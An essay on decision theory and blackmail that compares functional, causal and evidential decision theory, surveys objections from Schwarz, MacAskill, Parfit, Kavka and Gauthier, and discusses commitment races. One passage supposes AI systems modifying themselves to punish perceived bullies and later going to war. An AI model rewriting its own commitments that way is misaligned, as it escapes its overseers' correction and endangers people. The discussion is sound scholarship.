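Someone whose policy is to pay receives a threat whenever the prediction is right, so he expects to lose *q*. Someone whose policy is to refuse receives one only when the prediction is wrong, so he expects to lose 10(1 − *q*). Refusing is better when 10(1 − *q*) is less than *q*, or when *q* is above 10/11 (about 91%).

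| Accuracy, *q* | Payer expects to lose | Refuser expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.10 |

A blackmailer who predicts correctly nine times out of ten is not accurate enough for refusal to be the better policy. In Parfit's hitchhiker, by contrast, the driver only has to predict very slightly better than chance for paying to be the better policy. When the predictor guesses at random, the traveller who would pay is at most $10 worse off than the one who wouldn't, whereas someone who refuses blackmail loses ten times as much as someone who pays.

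In general, if paying costs *c* and the harm costs *h*, *q* has to be above *h*/(*h* + *c*). This threshold is only 60% with the figures from Counterfactual Blackmail, but about 99.9% with those from Mechanical Blackmail. The prediction has to be better when the harm is larger relative to the demand, so this argument is weakest for threats such as killing you for your wallet.

Using the single figure *q* makes both kinds of mistake equally common, but whether refusing is better depends on how often the blackmailer threatens each kind of person. If he threatens a fraction *a* of payers and a fraction *b* of refusers, a refuser does better whenever *a* is more than ten times *b*. A blackmailer who threatens 20% of payers and 1% of refusers predicts poorly, since he passes over most of the people who would have paid, but payers still lose 0.2 on average while refusers lose 0.1.

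A failed threat costs a blackmailer money, so he has some reason to be careful about whom he threatens. In the earlier example, he profits only if more than two thirds of his targets pay. If payers and refusers are equally common, he must threaten payers more than twice as often as refusers. But refusing is the better policy for a victim only if payers are threatened more than ten times as often as refusers. When the ratio is between two and ten, blackmail is profitable and paying is the cheaper policy for each victim.

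This gap disappears in the papers' dilemmas, because the blackmailer there would lose as much as the target. A woman who will lose $1,000,000 herself if her target refuses to hand over $1,000 has to be about 99.9% sure of him before she starts the program. If half of the possible targets would pay, that is exactly the level of care that makes refusal worthwhile. Many real threats would harm the blackmailer much less than the target, and in those cases the blackmailer's self-interest protects refusers less.

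Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a version of Mechanical Blackmail with imperfect prediction, in which the blackmailer always threatens agents who would pay and has a 0.09% chance of mistakenly threatening one who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses, even when it has the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. They add that the agent would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. This looks like a misprint, perhaps for 0.11%, because refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011%, and the two policies break even at 0.1%. Either way, an FDT agent gives in to some threats, which dath ilani children learn never to do.

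The prediction also has to depend on the agent's own decision procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* includes a predictor who uses only eye colour. Nearly all blue-eyed people make a certain choice, so she assumes the next one will too. An FDT agent with blue eyes would ignore her prediction when deciding, because its decision procedure has no effect on what she predicts. Similarly, a blackmailer might threaten rich people because 95% of them pay. His predictions are accurate enough to pass the 10/11 test, but a rich person who would refuse is just as likely to be threatened as one who would pay. A rich FDT agent would therefore pay, unless its decision was so closely tied to those of other rich people that they would all refuse together.

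### A letter that isn't a threat

The best-known blackmail problem in this literature isn't really about blackmail. In XOR Blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true, and also predicts how the homeowner would respond to a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000. It explains that the predictor has sent it only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she is going to pay, or there are termites and she isn't. ("XOR" is a programmer's term for "exactly one of the two".)

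An EDT agent pays because, given that the letter has come, paying means that she has no termites and refusing means that she does. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a homeowner who pays loses $1,001,000 if she has termites and $1,000 if she doesn't, while one who refuses loses $1,000,000 if she has termites and nothing if she doesn't. Paying makes her $1,000 worse off in both cases, so CDT and FDT agents refuse.

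CDT and FDT agents would explain their refusals differently. A CDT agent with termites would say that if it had paid, it would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000. That would mean the predictor had made a mistake, although she never does. An FDT agent with termites would say that if it had paid, it would still have had termites but would never have received the letter.

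An earlier version, Evidential Blackmail, shows how much money an agent can lose by following EDT. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in. The scandal would cost it $150 million, so the risk costs it $0.6 million on average. A researcher sends a letter of the same kind, asking for $100 million. If the AI follows EDT, he can send the letter whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, and collect the money. The AI then loses $100.2 million on average, and the chance of a scandal is still 0.4%.

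In both problems, the sender offers no bargain and doesn't threaten to do anything if the target refuses. He can't cause or prevent the loss. Whether the target gets a letter depends on a fact about the world and a prediction, and even someone who always refuses will get one when the news is bad. In ordinary extortion, by contrast, a reputation for refusing can prevent the harm itself.

| Problem | Demand | Possible loss | EDT | CDT | FDT |
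|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Evidential Blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

XOR Blackmail is a good argument against EDT, but it doesn't help decide whether to give in to threats, because CDT agents refuse in the first two problems and pay in the other two.

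### Why follow the better policy?

A causal decision theorist can accept these sums and still say that a blackmailer who spares refusers is just rewarding irrational people. *Cheating Death in Damascus* therefore looks for cases where CDT goes wrong in a way that almost everyone would recognise. In one, Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already decided whether to look in Damascus or Aleppo, using a perfect prediction of where you will be. You value your life at $1,000. For $1, you can buy a truly random coin that even Death can't predict.

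Without the coin you will certainly die, but if you let it choose your city, you have an even chance of living. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of its own choice, so whatever it believes about where he is, at least one city seems to offer an even chance or better. The agent values that city at $500 or more and the coin at only $499 after its $1 price, so it declines the coin and dies.

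I find it hard to see a good excuse for this, and it suggests that an agent should treat a prediction as depending on its choice.

But an EDT agent would also buy the coin, and EDT agents pay blackmailers. To justify refusing, you also need a reason to ignore the fact that the threat has already arrived.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent who expected blackmail would pay for a way to bind itself to refuse. They argue, as *Project Lawful* does, that it is then rational simply to act as if you were bound. They also think a correct decision theory should recommend its own use. CDT recommends that its followers stop using it before certain problems arise. An FDT agent that has received a blackmail letter doesn't want to switch to CDT, even temporarily, because it expects that a procedure that made such switches would attract more letters.

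Their main argument is the simplest one, that FDT agents get more of what they want. If CDT were correct, you might have to hide decision theory textbooks from people you love, in case they learned CDT and did worse.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the complaint that such problems reward irrationality by saying that a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. Blackmail is fair in this sense when the blackmailer cares only whether you would pay, not why. Scanning your brain and fining you for believing in CDT would be unfair, because the fine depends on your beliefs rather than your behaviour. They admit that they can't define fairness formally. For example, if somebody punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a certain FDT agent, that agent will always lose, even though the rule mentions only behaviour.

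"Doing better" also needs a definition. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes the literature for often saying that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. In Mechanical Blackmail with a 0.09% error rate, refusers lose less than payers on average across everyone the blackmailer considers. Among only those who have received the letter, refusers lose $1,000,000 each and payers lose $1,000. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects inferring what it is rational to do from how well a type of agent fares.

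Philosophers still disagree about FDT. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) calls it an interesting alternative but defends CDT on Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expects you to leave behind $1,000 in an open one. CDT says to take both boxes, while FDT says to take only the closed one. People who find FDT's advice absurd may prefer *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, which reaches the same recommendations by treating them as a way of cooperating with your past self.

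### Doing at least as well as a rock

Yudkowsky has a simpler argument that uses none of this theory. The May 2025 LessWrong post *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* quotes it at length. He claims that a rational agent should never do worse for itself than a rock would, because behaving like a rock is easy. Nobody threatens a rock, because it can't give in.

His example adds a third option, Nuke, to the prisoner's dilemma. If either player chooses it, both get −100. The players are programs that can read each other's code, or politicians with a record of doing what they say. One player can announce that it will defect if the other cooperates and choose Nuke otherwise. An older post, *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits Yudkowsky with a similar example, in which a Baron makes this threat to a Countess.

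With the payoffs from Yudkowsky's 2013 post on fairness, a player who gives in to the nuclear threat gets 0. A rock with "defect" written on it would get 2 in that player's place. Threatening the rock is pointless and the other player would lose 102 by nuking it, so the other player just defects.

A rock can't make deals, though, so it also misses the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation. Yudkowsky writes that where threats are concerned, an agent "would rather be a rock". He concludes that it should build in the ability to respond to offers that benefit both sides, but not to threats.

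People who reject FDT can still find this argument persuasive. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT itself recommends building agents that refuse blackmail, if you build them before the blackmailer has studied them. The argument is therefore strongest as advice to someone designing an agent or raising a child, and weaker for someone who has already received a blackmail letter.

One possible reason to make the rule against paying absolute is that an agent that never pays is easy to predict. If an agent instead pays whenever the blackmailer's error rate is above some threshold, the blackmailer has to guess how the agent will estimate that rate. Refusers depend on being predicted accurately, so an absolute rule can help them. However, they will sometimes refuse when a careful FDT calculation would have told them to pay.

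But everyone can recognize a rock, while a person who says he never gives in looks much like the many people who say so and then give in. Yudkowsky also makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. The LessWrong post explores this exception with the example of a threatener who nukes rocks anyway so that nobody gains by becoming one.

### What nobody has proved

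FDT requires an agent to imagine its decision procedure producing an output other than its actual one. Since the procedure is a mathematical function, this is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 equals some other number. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of how to do this. In their examples they simply draw a diagram of what depends on what, and they say that working out such diagrams from evidence is perhaps the largest open problem in the field. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that FDT also needs a way to measure how similar two algorithms are, for cases in which the predictor's model of the agent is only roughly right.

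The diagram for Mechanical Blackmail is easy to draw because the blackmailer is a predictor with a fixed rule. She responds to the target's policy, and he doesn't have to respond to hers. Two agents trying to predict each other are much harder to represent. The target wants the blackmailer's behaviour to depend on his refusal, while the blackmailer wants the target's behaviour to depend on her threat. The papers don't specify which dependence holds.

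Yudkowsky has admitted that part of his position is unproven. In November 2024 the blog *Astral Codex Ten* published his remarks on how Muslim voters in the United States might bargain with Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, and an archive page titled *decision theory* reproduces them. He said that a sensible analysis would need both logical decision theory and "folk theorems" that "seem like they ought to be proven someday". The field doesn't yet have the mathematical framework to prove them. He added that CDT can't provide one because it has no notion of fairness.

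If you judge by policies, the case for refusing a blackmailer who predicts well and leaves refusers alone follows from simple arithmetic. It is only a conjecture that refusal is also right between two sophisticated agents who disagree about what is fair.

In the same remarks, Yudkowsky said that threats can make good sense against an agent that is bad at decision theory. He suggested that somebody who offers you $1 in the ultimatum game would probably offer you all $10 if you set up a nuclear device to go off otherwise. An agent that follows his theory and refuses to give in to threats may therefore still make them.

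## The objection that refusing is irrational once the threat has been made

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He later published his objections in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He grants that an agent may be better off being the kind that refuses blackmail, but he denies that this makes refusing rational. His view is standard among academic decision theorists.

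### One dollar or ruin

In Schwarz's Blackmail example, Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy has found out. If she demands hush money and he exposes her instead, his secret also comes out and both suffer. Stormy knows that Donald would be better off paying, so she has a reason to blackmail him. If she knew he was irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. Decision theorists usually treat this as a case where someone would be better off irrational, but Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that exposing her is the rational choice.

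Schwarz then changes the numbers to make that conclusion look absurd. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people will react, but not perfect. You are certain you will never be in this position again, so refusing won't discourage anybody else. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz can't see how that is relevant to someone who has already received the demand: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

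The example works only if the blackmailer is a very good predictor. In 2022 a commenter pointed out to Schwarz that an FDT agent will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. If ruin would cost you $100,000 and the blackmailer demands $1, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer misjudges fewer than about one person in 100,000. No human blackmailer is that accurate, so in practice Schwarz and an FDT agent would both pay the dollar.

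Schwarz replied that FDT still recommends refusing at some level of accuracy. If the blackmailer is wrong once in a million times, a refuser loses 10 cents on average and a payer loses about $1. But a refuser who gets a demand anyway loses $100,000 to save $1.

He admits that this isn't much of an objection. He finds refusing insane, Yudkowsky and Soares find paying irrational, and neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

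### MacAskill's bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill tries to supply such a premise, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you know exactly what situation you are in and what each option will get you, you should take the option that gets you the most. Someone violates this principle if they refuse to pay $1 when they know for certain that ruin will follow.

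In MacAskill's own example, Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would choose, and she put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

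According to MacAskill, FDT tells you to take Left and burn, even though you can see the bomb. The reasoning is that if your decision procedure produced "Left", the simulation would have too, so there would almost certainly be no bomb and you would save $100. As a policy, taking Left is worth it for anyone who values their life at less than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

The person facing the boxes in Bomb is in much the same position as a refuser who has received a blackmail letter, although Bomb involves no threat. The predictor has already made her mistake, a small payment would avoid a terrible harm, and there is no reputation left to protect.

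MacAskill also doubts that FDT gives definite advice about blackmail. FDT treats a prediction that depends on the agent's decision procedure differently from one that is only a statistical guess, and there is no sharp line between the two. A tiny change in how the blackmailer makes her prediction could therefore switch the advice from paying to refusing.

Worse, there may be no fact about whether two physical systems are running the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly where ours would leave it out. It may be computing a different function, or its makers may use the minus sign to mean "positive", and you can't find out which by examining the machine. This is a serious gap in FDT, but filling it wouldn't satisfy MacAskill. In Bomb, the predictor simulates you, and he still thinks you should take Right.

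### Making yourself irrational

Both critics rely on an older idea, that it can be rational to make yourself irrational. Derek Parfit illustrated it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a story he called Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery.

A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him call the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber says he will start shooting the man's children, one by one, unless the man opens his safe and hands over his gold within five minutes. Handing over the gold would be irrational, because the robber would probably kill the whole family to stop them describing his car. Ignoring the threat would also be irrational, because the robber would probably kill one child to prove that he meant it.

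The father has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks it. He then tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore wants them killed. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only run. The robber also has less reason to kill him, because in this state the father can't write down the car's number plate.

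Parfit concludes that taking the drug is rational, but that what the father does under its influence is not. Begging a robber to shoot your children is still irrational, even though it happens to be useful here.

MacAskill proposes to treat refusing blackmail in the same way. He separates the standard that makes an act right from the procedure a person should use to choose acts. In chess the standard is checkmate, but players do better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. The view he calls global causal decision theory judges acts, characters and rules each by their own effects. It can therefore be best to be a person who refuses blackmail, on this view, even though refusing is the wrong act when the demand comes.

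The robber watches the father's drug take effect before deciding what to do, so an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) would drink it. Refusing in Schwarz's example cannot affect the blackmailer's prediction, because she made it before you chose.

### Kavka and Gauthier on deterrent intentions

Philosophers debated the same point in discussions of nuclear deterrence. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a country that can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people without doing enough good to justify the deaths. Kavka argues that the country's leaders would be right to form the intention but wrong to carry it out. He is writing mainly about morality, but he thinks rationality raises the same problem.

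He adds that a rational and good person can't simply decide to have such an intention. You can vow to retaliate, but a rational intention has to come from your own view of the reasons for acting, and you know that you will have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. To form the intention, you would have to make yourself more vengeful, perhaps through a programme of re-education. Similarly, a blackmail victim who believes that paying will be sensible once a letter comes can't sincerely resolve to refuse just because the resolution would be useful.

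David Gauthier argued in 1984 that a rational intention makes the intended act rational too. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out the core of the argument. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, and intending to retaliate is rational because it prevents the attack, so retaliating must be rational. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, similarly held that someone who was right to make a threat needs no separate justification for carrying it out.

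David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, sided with Kavka. He argued that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, so one can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. MacIntosh also discusses an objection by Mark Vorobej, who was willing to judge acts by the disposition behind them. Vorobej objected that the best disposition changes when the attack comes, because being disposed to retaliate might save the country beforehand but can only cause more deaths afterwards.

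Gauthier eventually conceded the point about threats, though not about promises. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) discusses a puzzle of Kavka's. A rich man will give you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning that will make you ill for a day. He is very good at reading intentions, and you get the money whether you drink or not. Kavka thinks drinking would be irrational, which makes the intention very hard to form. Gauthier thinks you should drink. He points out that you would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin, if that were the only way to get the million, and that simply deciding to drink is less trouble.

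But Gauthier now adds that you should keep a commitment only if you will end up better off than if you had never made it. Two farming examples show how this condition separates promises from threats. In the first, your neighbour helps with your harvest because you have promised to help with his, but you are about to retire to Florida, where your reputation won't matter. In the second, you have threatened to let a lane you share go to ruin if he stops helping to maintain it, although you need it yourself, and he stops.

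| Commitment | Compared with never having made it | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Help the neighbour who helped you | Better off, because you had help with your harvest | Yes |
| Drink the toxin | Better off by $1 million, less a day's illness | Yes |
| Let the lane go to ruin | Worse off, because you have no usable lane | No |
| Refuse a blackmailer who has threatened you anyway | Worse off, because you suffer 10 instead of paying 1 | No |

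The last row applies Gauthier's test to the blackmail victim from the earlier example, who would have paid if he had never resolved to refuse. The test gives a reason to treat blackmail differently from Parfit's hitchhiker, although FDT treats them alike. The hitchhiker who pays in town is alive because he is the kind of person who pays, whereas a refuser who gets a blackmail letter is worse off because of his disposition to refuse.

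The result can change if the commitment is part of a general policy. Gauthier's example is a firm that always retaliates when competitors cut prices. One act of retaliation may lose money, but it can be rational if the firm is better off overall with the policy than without it. By the same reasoning, a victim could rationally accept a harm of 10 if his policy of refusing had spared him at least ten other payments of 1. Gauthier suggests that a policy of "threat resistance" may be the rational response to people who make threats.

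He excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the whole policy could ever gain. Dath ilan's rule for refusing threats has no similar limit. If it did, it would not let Schwarz's victim refuse, since he would need to have been spared about 100,000 demands for $1 to make up for his ruin.

### If the policy decides whether the threat comes

Defenders of FDT reply that Schwarz starts evaluating agents too late. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, the AI researcher Abram Demski argues that a decision problem should come with a reliable way of putting agents into it, and that we should score agents on everything that can happen to them along the way. In a blackmail problem, this includes the stage when the blackmailer chooses whom to threaten, and refusers do well at that stage.

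Demski describes this as judging a choice by the probabilities you had before you learned your situation. MacAskill finds the standard odd, because if you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then found that you prefer hummus, you should obviously order hummus. Demski agrees that you should order hummus, since the best policy in advance was to order whichever you turned out to like. His standard departs from common sense only when what happens in one situation depends on what you would do in another, as it does with a predictor.

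Suppose a victim knows that the threat is real and that the blackmailer misjudged him. He would like to refuse in general but pay when she has made a mistake. But every letter a refuser gets is a mistake, so this amounts to paying whenever a letter comes. The blackmailer could foresee that and would send him letters on purpose, so his policy would no longer deter her.

Giving in once the threat has been made is safe only if the situation after a wrong prediction looks different from the one the blackmailer imagines when she makes her predictions. Another commenter makes this point about Bomb. If the simulated you saw an empty Left box, you can plan to take Left when it looks empty and Right when you see a bomb, and the predictor will still leave Left empty almost every time. Updateless decision theory (UDT) then recommends taking Right, as MacAskill does.

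In the ordinary case, this reply explains why nobody can have both the protection of a policy of refusing and the option of paying. Schwarz can accept that, but he would say that the victim has already had any protection his policy would give him, and that paying now can't take it away.

### If the victim might be the prediction

The LessWrong user dxu replied that Schwarz's example doesn't specify whether the person being blackmailed is the real you or a hypothetical version of you whose response the blackmailer is working out. If you are going to refuse, a good predictor will almost never threaten the real you, so you are probably hypothetical.

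Taken literally, this could persuade even a CDT agent. Suppose the blackmailer predicts people by simulating them in such detail that the simulated people think they are real, and you care only about the real you. If you are in the simulation, refusing prevents the threat and saves the real you from losing 1. If you are real, you lose 10 by refusing and 1 by paying. So refusing is better if you are more than 90% sure that you are in the simulation.

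Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. For a victim who knows the threat is real, the chance of being in a simulation is zero, so the simulation argument gives him no reason to refuse. The argument also doesn't help against ordinary blackmailers, because someone who predicts your response by asking your former business partners hasn't created a second person who might be you.

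Soares and Fallenstein made a weaker claim, that a refuser acts as if he couldn't tell whether he was facing the real threat. That avoids the problem, but then he needs another reason to act that way, and the obvious one is that doing so is a good policy.

### If a good agent wouldn't need to bind itself

Yudkowsky and Soares object to an agent that would pay to restrict its own choices when it could just refuse. Gauthier uses the example of a couch to make the same point about the toxin puzzle. He complains that on Kavka's view a rational agent faces the task of "outwitting her own rationality".

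Schwarz agrees that such an agent would be badly designed for a world full of blackmailers, but he would keep CDT and give the agent some pride. If giving in would hurt Donald as much as losing 10, then paying would leave him 11 worse off and the threatened harm would leave him 10 worse off. He therefore refuses, and Stormy has no reason to threaten him. MacIntosh similarly thinks that in deterrence the leaders should change what they want, so that retaliating serves their preferences when the time comes.

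One of Schwarz's commenters objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategies. The two designs also behave differently. A proud agent refuses even when its refusal couldn't have deterred anyone, such as when a threatener picks his victims at random. An FDT agent would pay him if paying left it better off than refusing. Lewis also noticed that if you give yourself a desire for revenge that conflicts with everything else you want, acting on it satisfies that desire but frustrates the others.

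When the prediction has already failed, the proud victim still has a motive for refusing, because he would hate to pay. The FDT victim, who has no such feeling, can only say that whoever designed him was right to make him refuse. A programmer or a parent could accept that as a reason to produce refusers, and so could Schwarz, but he disputes that it is also a reason for the victim to refuse.

### Acts, policies and winnings

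The two sides agree about who gets blackmailed and how much each person loses, but disagree about what a theory of rational choice should evaluate: single acts, as in CDT, the outputs of a decision procedure, as in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, or whole policies, as in UDT. MacAskill finds it odd to present FDT and CDT as rivals, because one can use CDT to judge acts and still care which decision procedure works best.

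Yudkowsky and Soares try to settle this by arguing that FDT agents get more of what they want. MacAskill finds several versions of this claim in their paper. Sometimes they mean that the agents do better over their lives, and sometimes that the agents would do better on average if they faced the same problem repeatedly. Elsewhere they say the agents do better "in expectation" without saying when the agent forms the expectation.

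Whether refusers or payers do better depends on which people you compare. As in Mechanical Blackmail, refusers can do better among all the people a blackmailer considers, while payers do better among those she threatens. The two sides disagree about whether your chances of being threatened matter to what you should do after a threat. Using the larger group assumes that they do, and using the smaller group assumes that they don't, so comparing winnings can't resolve the disagreement.

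Restricting the comparison to "fair" problems, in which only the agent's own behaviour matters, doesn't settle the dispute. Schwarz expects defenders of CDT to answer that Yudkowsky and Soares's standard examples are unfair, because the outcome also depends on something the agent can no longer control. In a blackmail case, that would be the arrival of the threat.

Critics sometimes try to show that FDT does badly by inventing worlds that are hostile to it. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reader correctly replied that you can invent such a world for any decision theory, so the example is a weak objection to FDT in particular. But it does support MacAskill's view that the best theory to teach a child depends on what world the child will live in. He could approve of teaching dath ilani children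 to refuse threats and still think that an adult acts irrationally by following the lesson once a blackmailer has made the mistake of threatening them.

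## The objection that threateners can commit themselves too

Schwarz and MacAskill think a victim should choose the best act once the demand has arrived. Another group of critics, most of whom study conflict between AI systems, let him choose a policy instead, but object that the blackmailer can choose one too. If a target gains from a policy of refusing no matter what the blackmailer does, the blackmailer gains in the same way from a policy of always threatening. The argument for refusal doesn't establish which of them has to adapt to the other.

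Parfit came close to this in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines people who can't hide their dispositions. Someone who becomes a "threat-fulfiller", carrying out his threats even at a loss to himself, can enslave the others by threatening to destroy everyone. Parfit's remedy is to become a "threat-ignorer", whom a threat-fulfiller has no reason to threaten. In his example, two people share a desert island, and one uses the threat of a bomb to make the other work for him. The slave turns himself into a threat-ignorer and goes free. But Parfit adds that this works because the man with the bomb foolishly forgot to threaten that he would ignore any such change.

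### Who adapts to whom

In the earlier blackmail example, the target loses 1 by paying and 10 if he is harmed, and the blackmailer loses 2 by inflicting the harm. A responsive threatener foresees what each target would do and threatens only those who would pay. An unresponsive threatener threatens everyone and punishes every refusal. The table gives the target's result and then the threatener's.

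| Target's policy | Unresponsive threatener | Responsive threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| Pay only unresponsive threateners | −1 and +1 | 0 and 0 |
| Never pay | −10 and −2 | 0 and 0 |

Against either kind of threatener, a target who pays only the unresponsive ones does at least as well as a target who never pays. So never paying helps a target only if it changes which kind of threatener he meets. Likewise, being unresponsive helps a threatener only against targets who look at his policy and adjust. It gains him nothing against targets who always pay and leaves him 2 worse off against targets who never pay.

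That leaves two stable outcomes. Either the target never pays and the threatener adapts by leaving him alone, or the threatener threatens everyone and the target adapts by paying. If neither adapts, they end up at −10 and −2.

An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) belongs in the middle row, because it gives in to a threat when refusing wouldn't have prevented it. Dath ilani children learn the policy in the bottom row.

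Better information about each other doesn't obviously help. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when extortion is feasible, considers two agents who can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. Such agents have a known way to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. With threats, the threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, but the target might just as plausibly foresee an unbreakable commitment to punish and give in. The analysis finds "no obvious solution" even in this ideal case.

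### When some threateners are unresponsive

Suppose every threatener predicts perfectly, but a share *r* of them is unresponsive. Each target meets one threatener and can't tell which kind it is.

Someone who always pays receives a threat from either kind of threatener, so he loses 1. Someone who always refuses receives threats only from the unresponsive kind, who then harm him, so he loses 10*r* on average. Refusing is better only when *r* is below one tenth.

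In general, *r* has to be below the demand divided by the harm. With the figures from Counterfactual Blackmail ($100 million against $150 million), up to two thirds of threateners can be unresponsive. The limit is only one in a thousand with the figures from Mechanical Blackmail, and one in 100,000 for Schwarz's victim.

These limits resemble the earlier ones for prediction errors, but the problem is different. Better prediction would stop a blackmailer who threatens refusers by mistake, but it wouldn't stop an unresponsive threatener, who already knows that you will refuse.

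Defenders of refusal would reply that *r* isn't fixed, because refusing makes unresponsive threats unprofitable. The arithmetic partly supports them. If a fraction *s* of targets pay, a responsive threatener collects 1 from each of them and leaves the rest alone, so he averages *s* per target. An unresponsive one averages *s* − 2(1 − *s*), and the gap between the two grows with each additional refuser.

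Suppose that both targets and threateners gradually copy whoever is doing best. If *r* starts at 5%, refusers lose 0.5 and payers lose 1, so more targets refuse, unresponsive threateners do worse, and *r* falls further. If *r* starts at 20%, refusers lose 2 and payers still lose 1, so targets stop refusing. Once nearly everyone pays, the two kinds of threatener earn almost the same, so there is little to push *r* down. Unresponsive threateners still do slightly worse because a few targets refuse, so *r* might eventually fall below 10%, provided that nothing keeps producing new unresponsive threateners.

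So refusal can lower *r*, but reliably only where *r* is already low. Refusal also has this effect only if threateners learn from their losses. A threatener who committed himself before he knew anything about his targets won't change because they refuse, and neither will somebody who makes only one threat in his life.

The result also depends on targets being unable to tell the two kinds of threatener apart. If an unresponsive threatener can prove that he is unresponsive, targets who follow the middle row of the table will pay him and refuse everyone else. Responsive threateners then have a good reason to become unresponsive and prove it.

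### Commitment races

Schelling's house buyer got his price by binding himself before the seller did. In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo asks what happens when both sides know this tactic. He worries about agents he calls consequentialists, who consider only the expected consequences of their options, not how those options arose. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect.

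In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. The first to throw his steering wheel out the window wins, provided the other driver sees him do it. Each therefore wants to commit first, and both may commit at once.

An agent commits "first" here if it settles its policy before it learns, or works out, what the other has committed to, even if the other committed earlier in time. An agent can therefore lose the race by thinking too long, because it may realise before it commits that its opponent will never back down, and then have to give in. This gives it a reason to commit early, when it knows least.

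Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and when they meet years later they go to war.

Economists take both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions seriously, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose Ann can gain 5 while Ben gains 10, each further unit Ann gains reduces Ben's gain by 2, and both get nothing if they disagree. The most either could gain is 10. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives Ann 5 and Ben 10. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of their maximum, which comes to about 6.67 each. If Ann punishes anyone who offers her less than 6.67 and Ben punishes anyone who offers him less than 10,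 they fight, and each sincerely believes that the other started it.

An obvious objection is that no intelligent agent would make such a stupid commitment. Kokotajlo replies that agents face pressure to commit early, before they have become wise. He isn't certain that the problem is big. But when he first heard about updateless decision theory (UDT), he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad he had no way to bind himself to that.

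Kokotajlo agreed with a commenter that it helps if an agent makes its commitment conditional, leaving room for what it learns later, but somebody still has to choose the conditions. While choosing exceptions, the agent may discover that a certain kind of opponent will threaten it regardless, and a cowardly agent will then add an exception for that opponent.

Another commenter pointed out that a driver can defeat the steering-wheel trick by wearing a blindfold, because a commitment he can't see won't make him swerve. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is also a commitment, since the driver now has to act on whatever he believed beforehand.

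The table below shows the game for two blindfolded drivers, using numbers from Mikhail Samin, who defends Yudkowsky's position. Each cell gives your result first, then the other driver's.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver holds course |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0 and 0 | −1 and 5 |
| You hold course | 5 and −1 | −100 and −100 |

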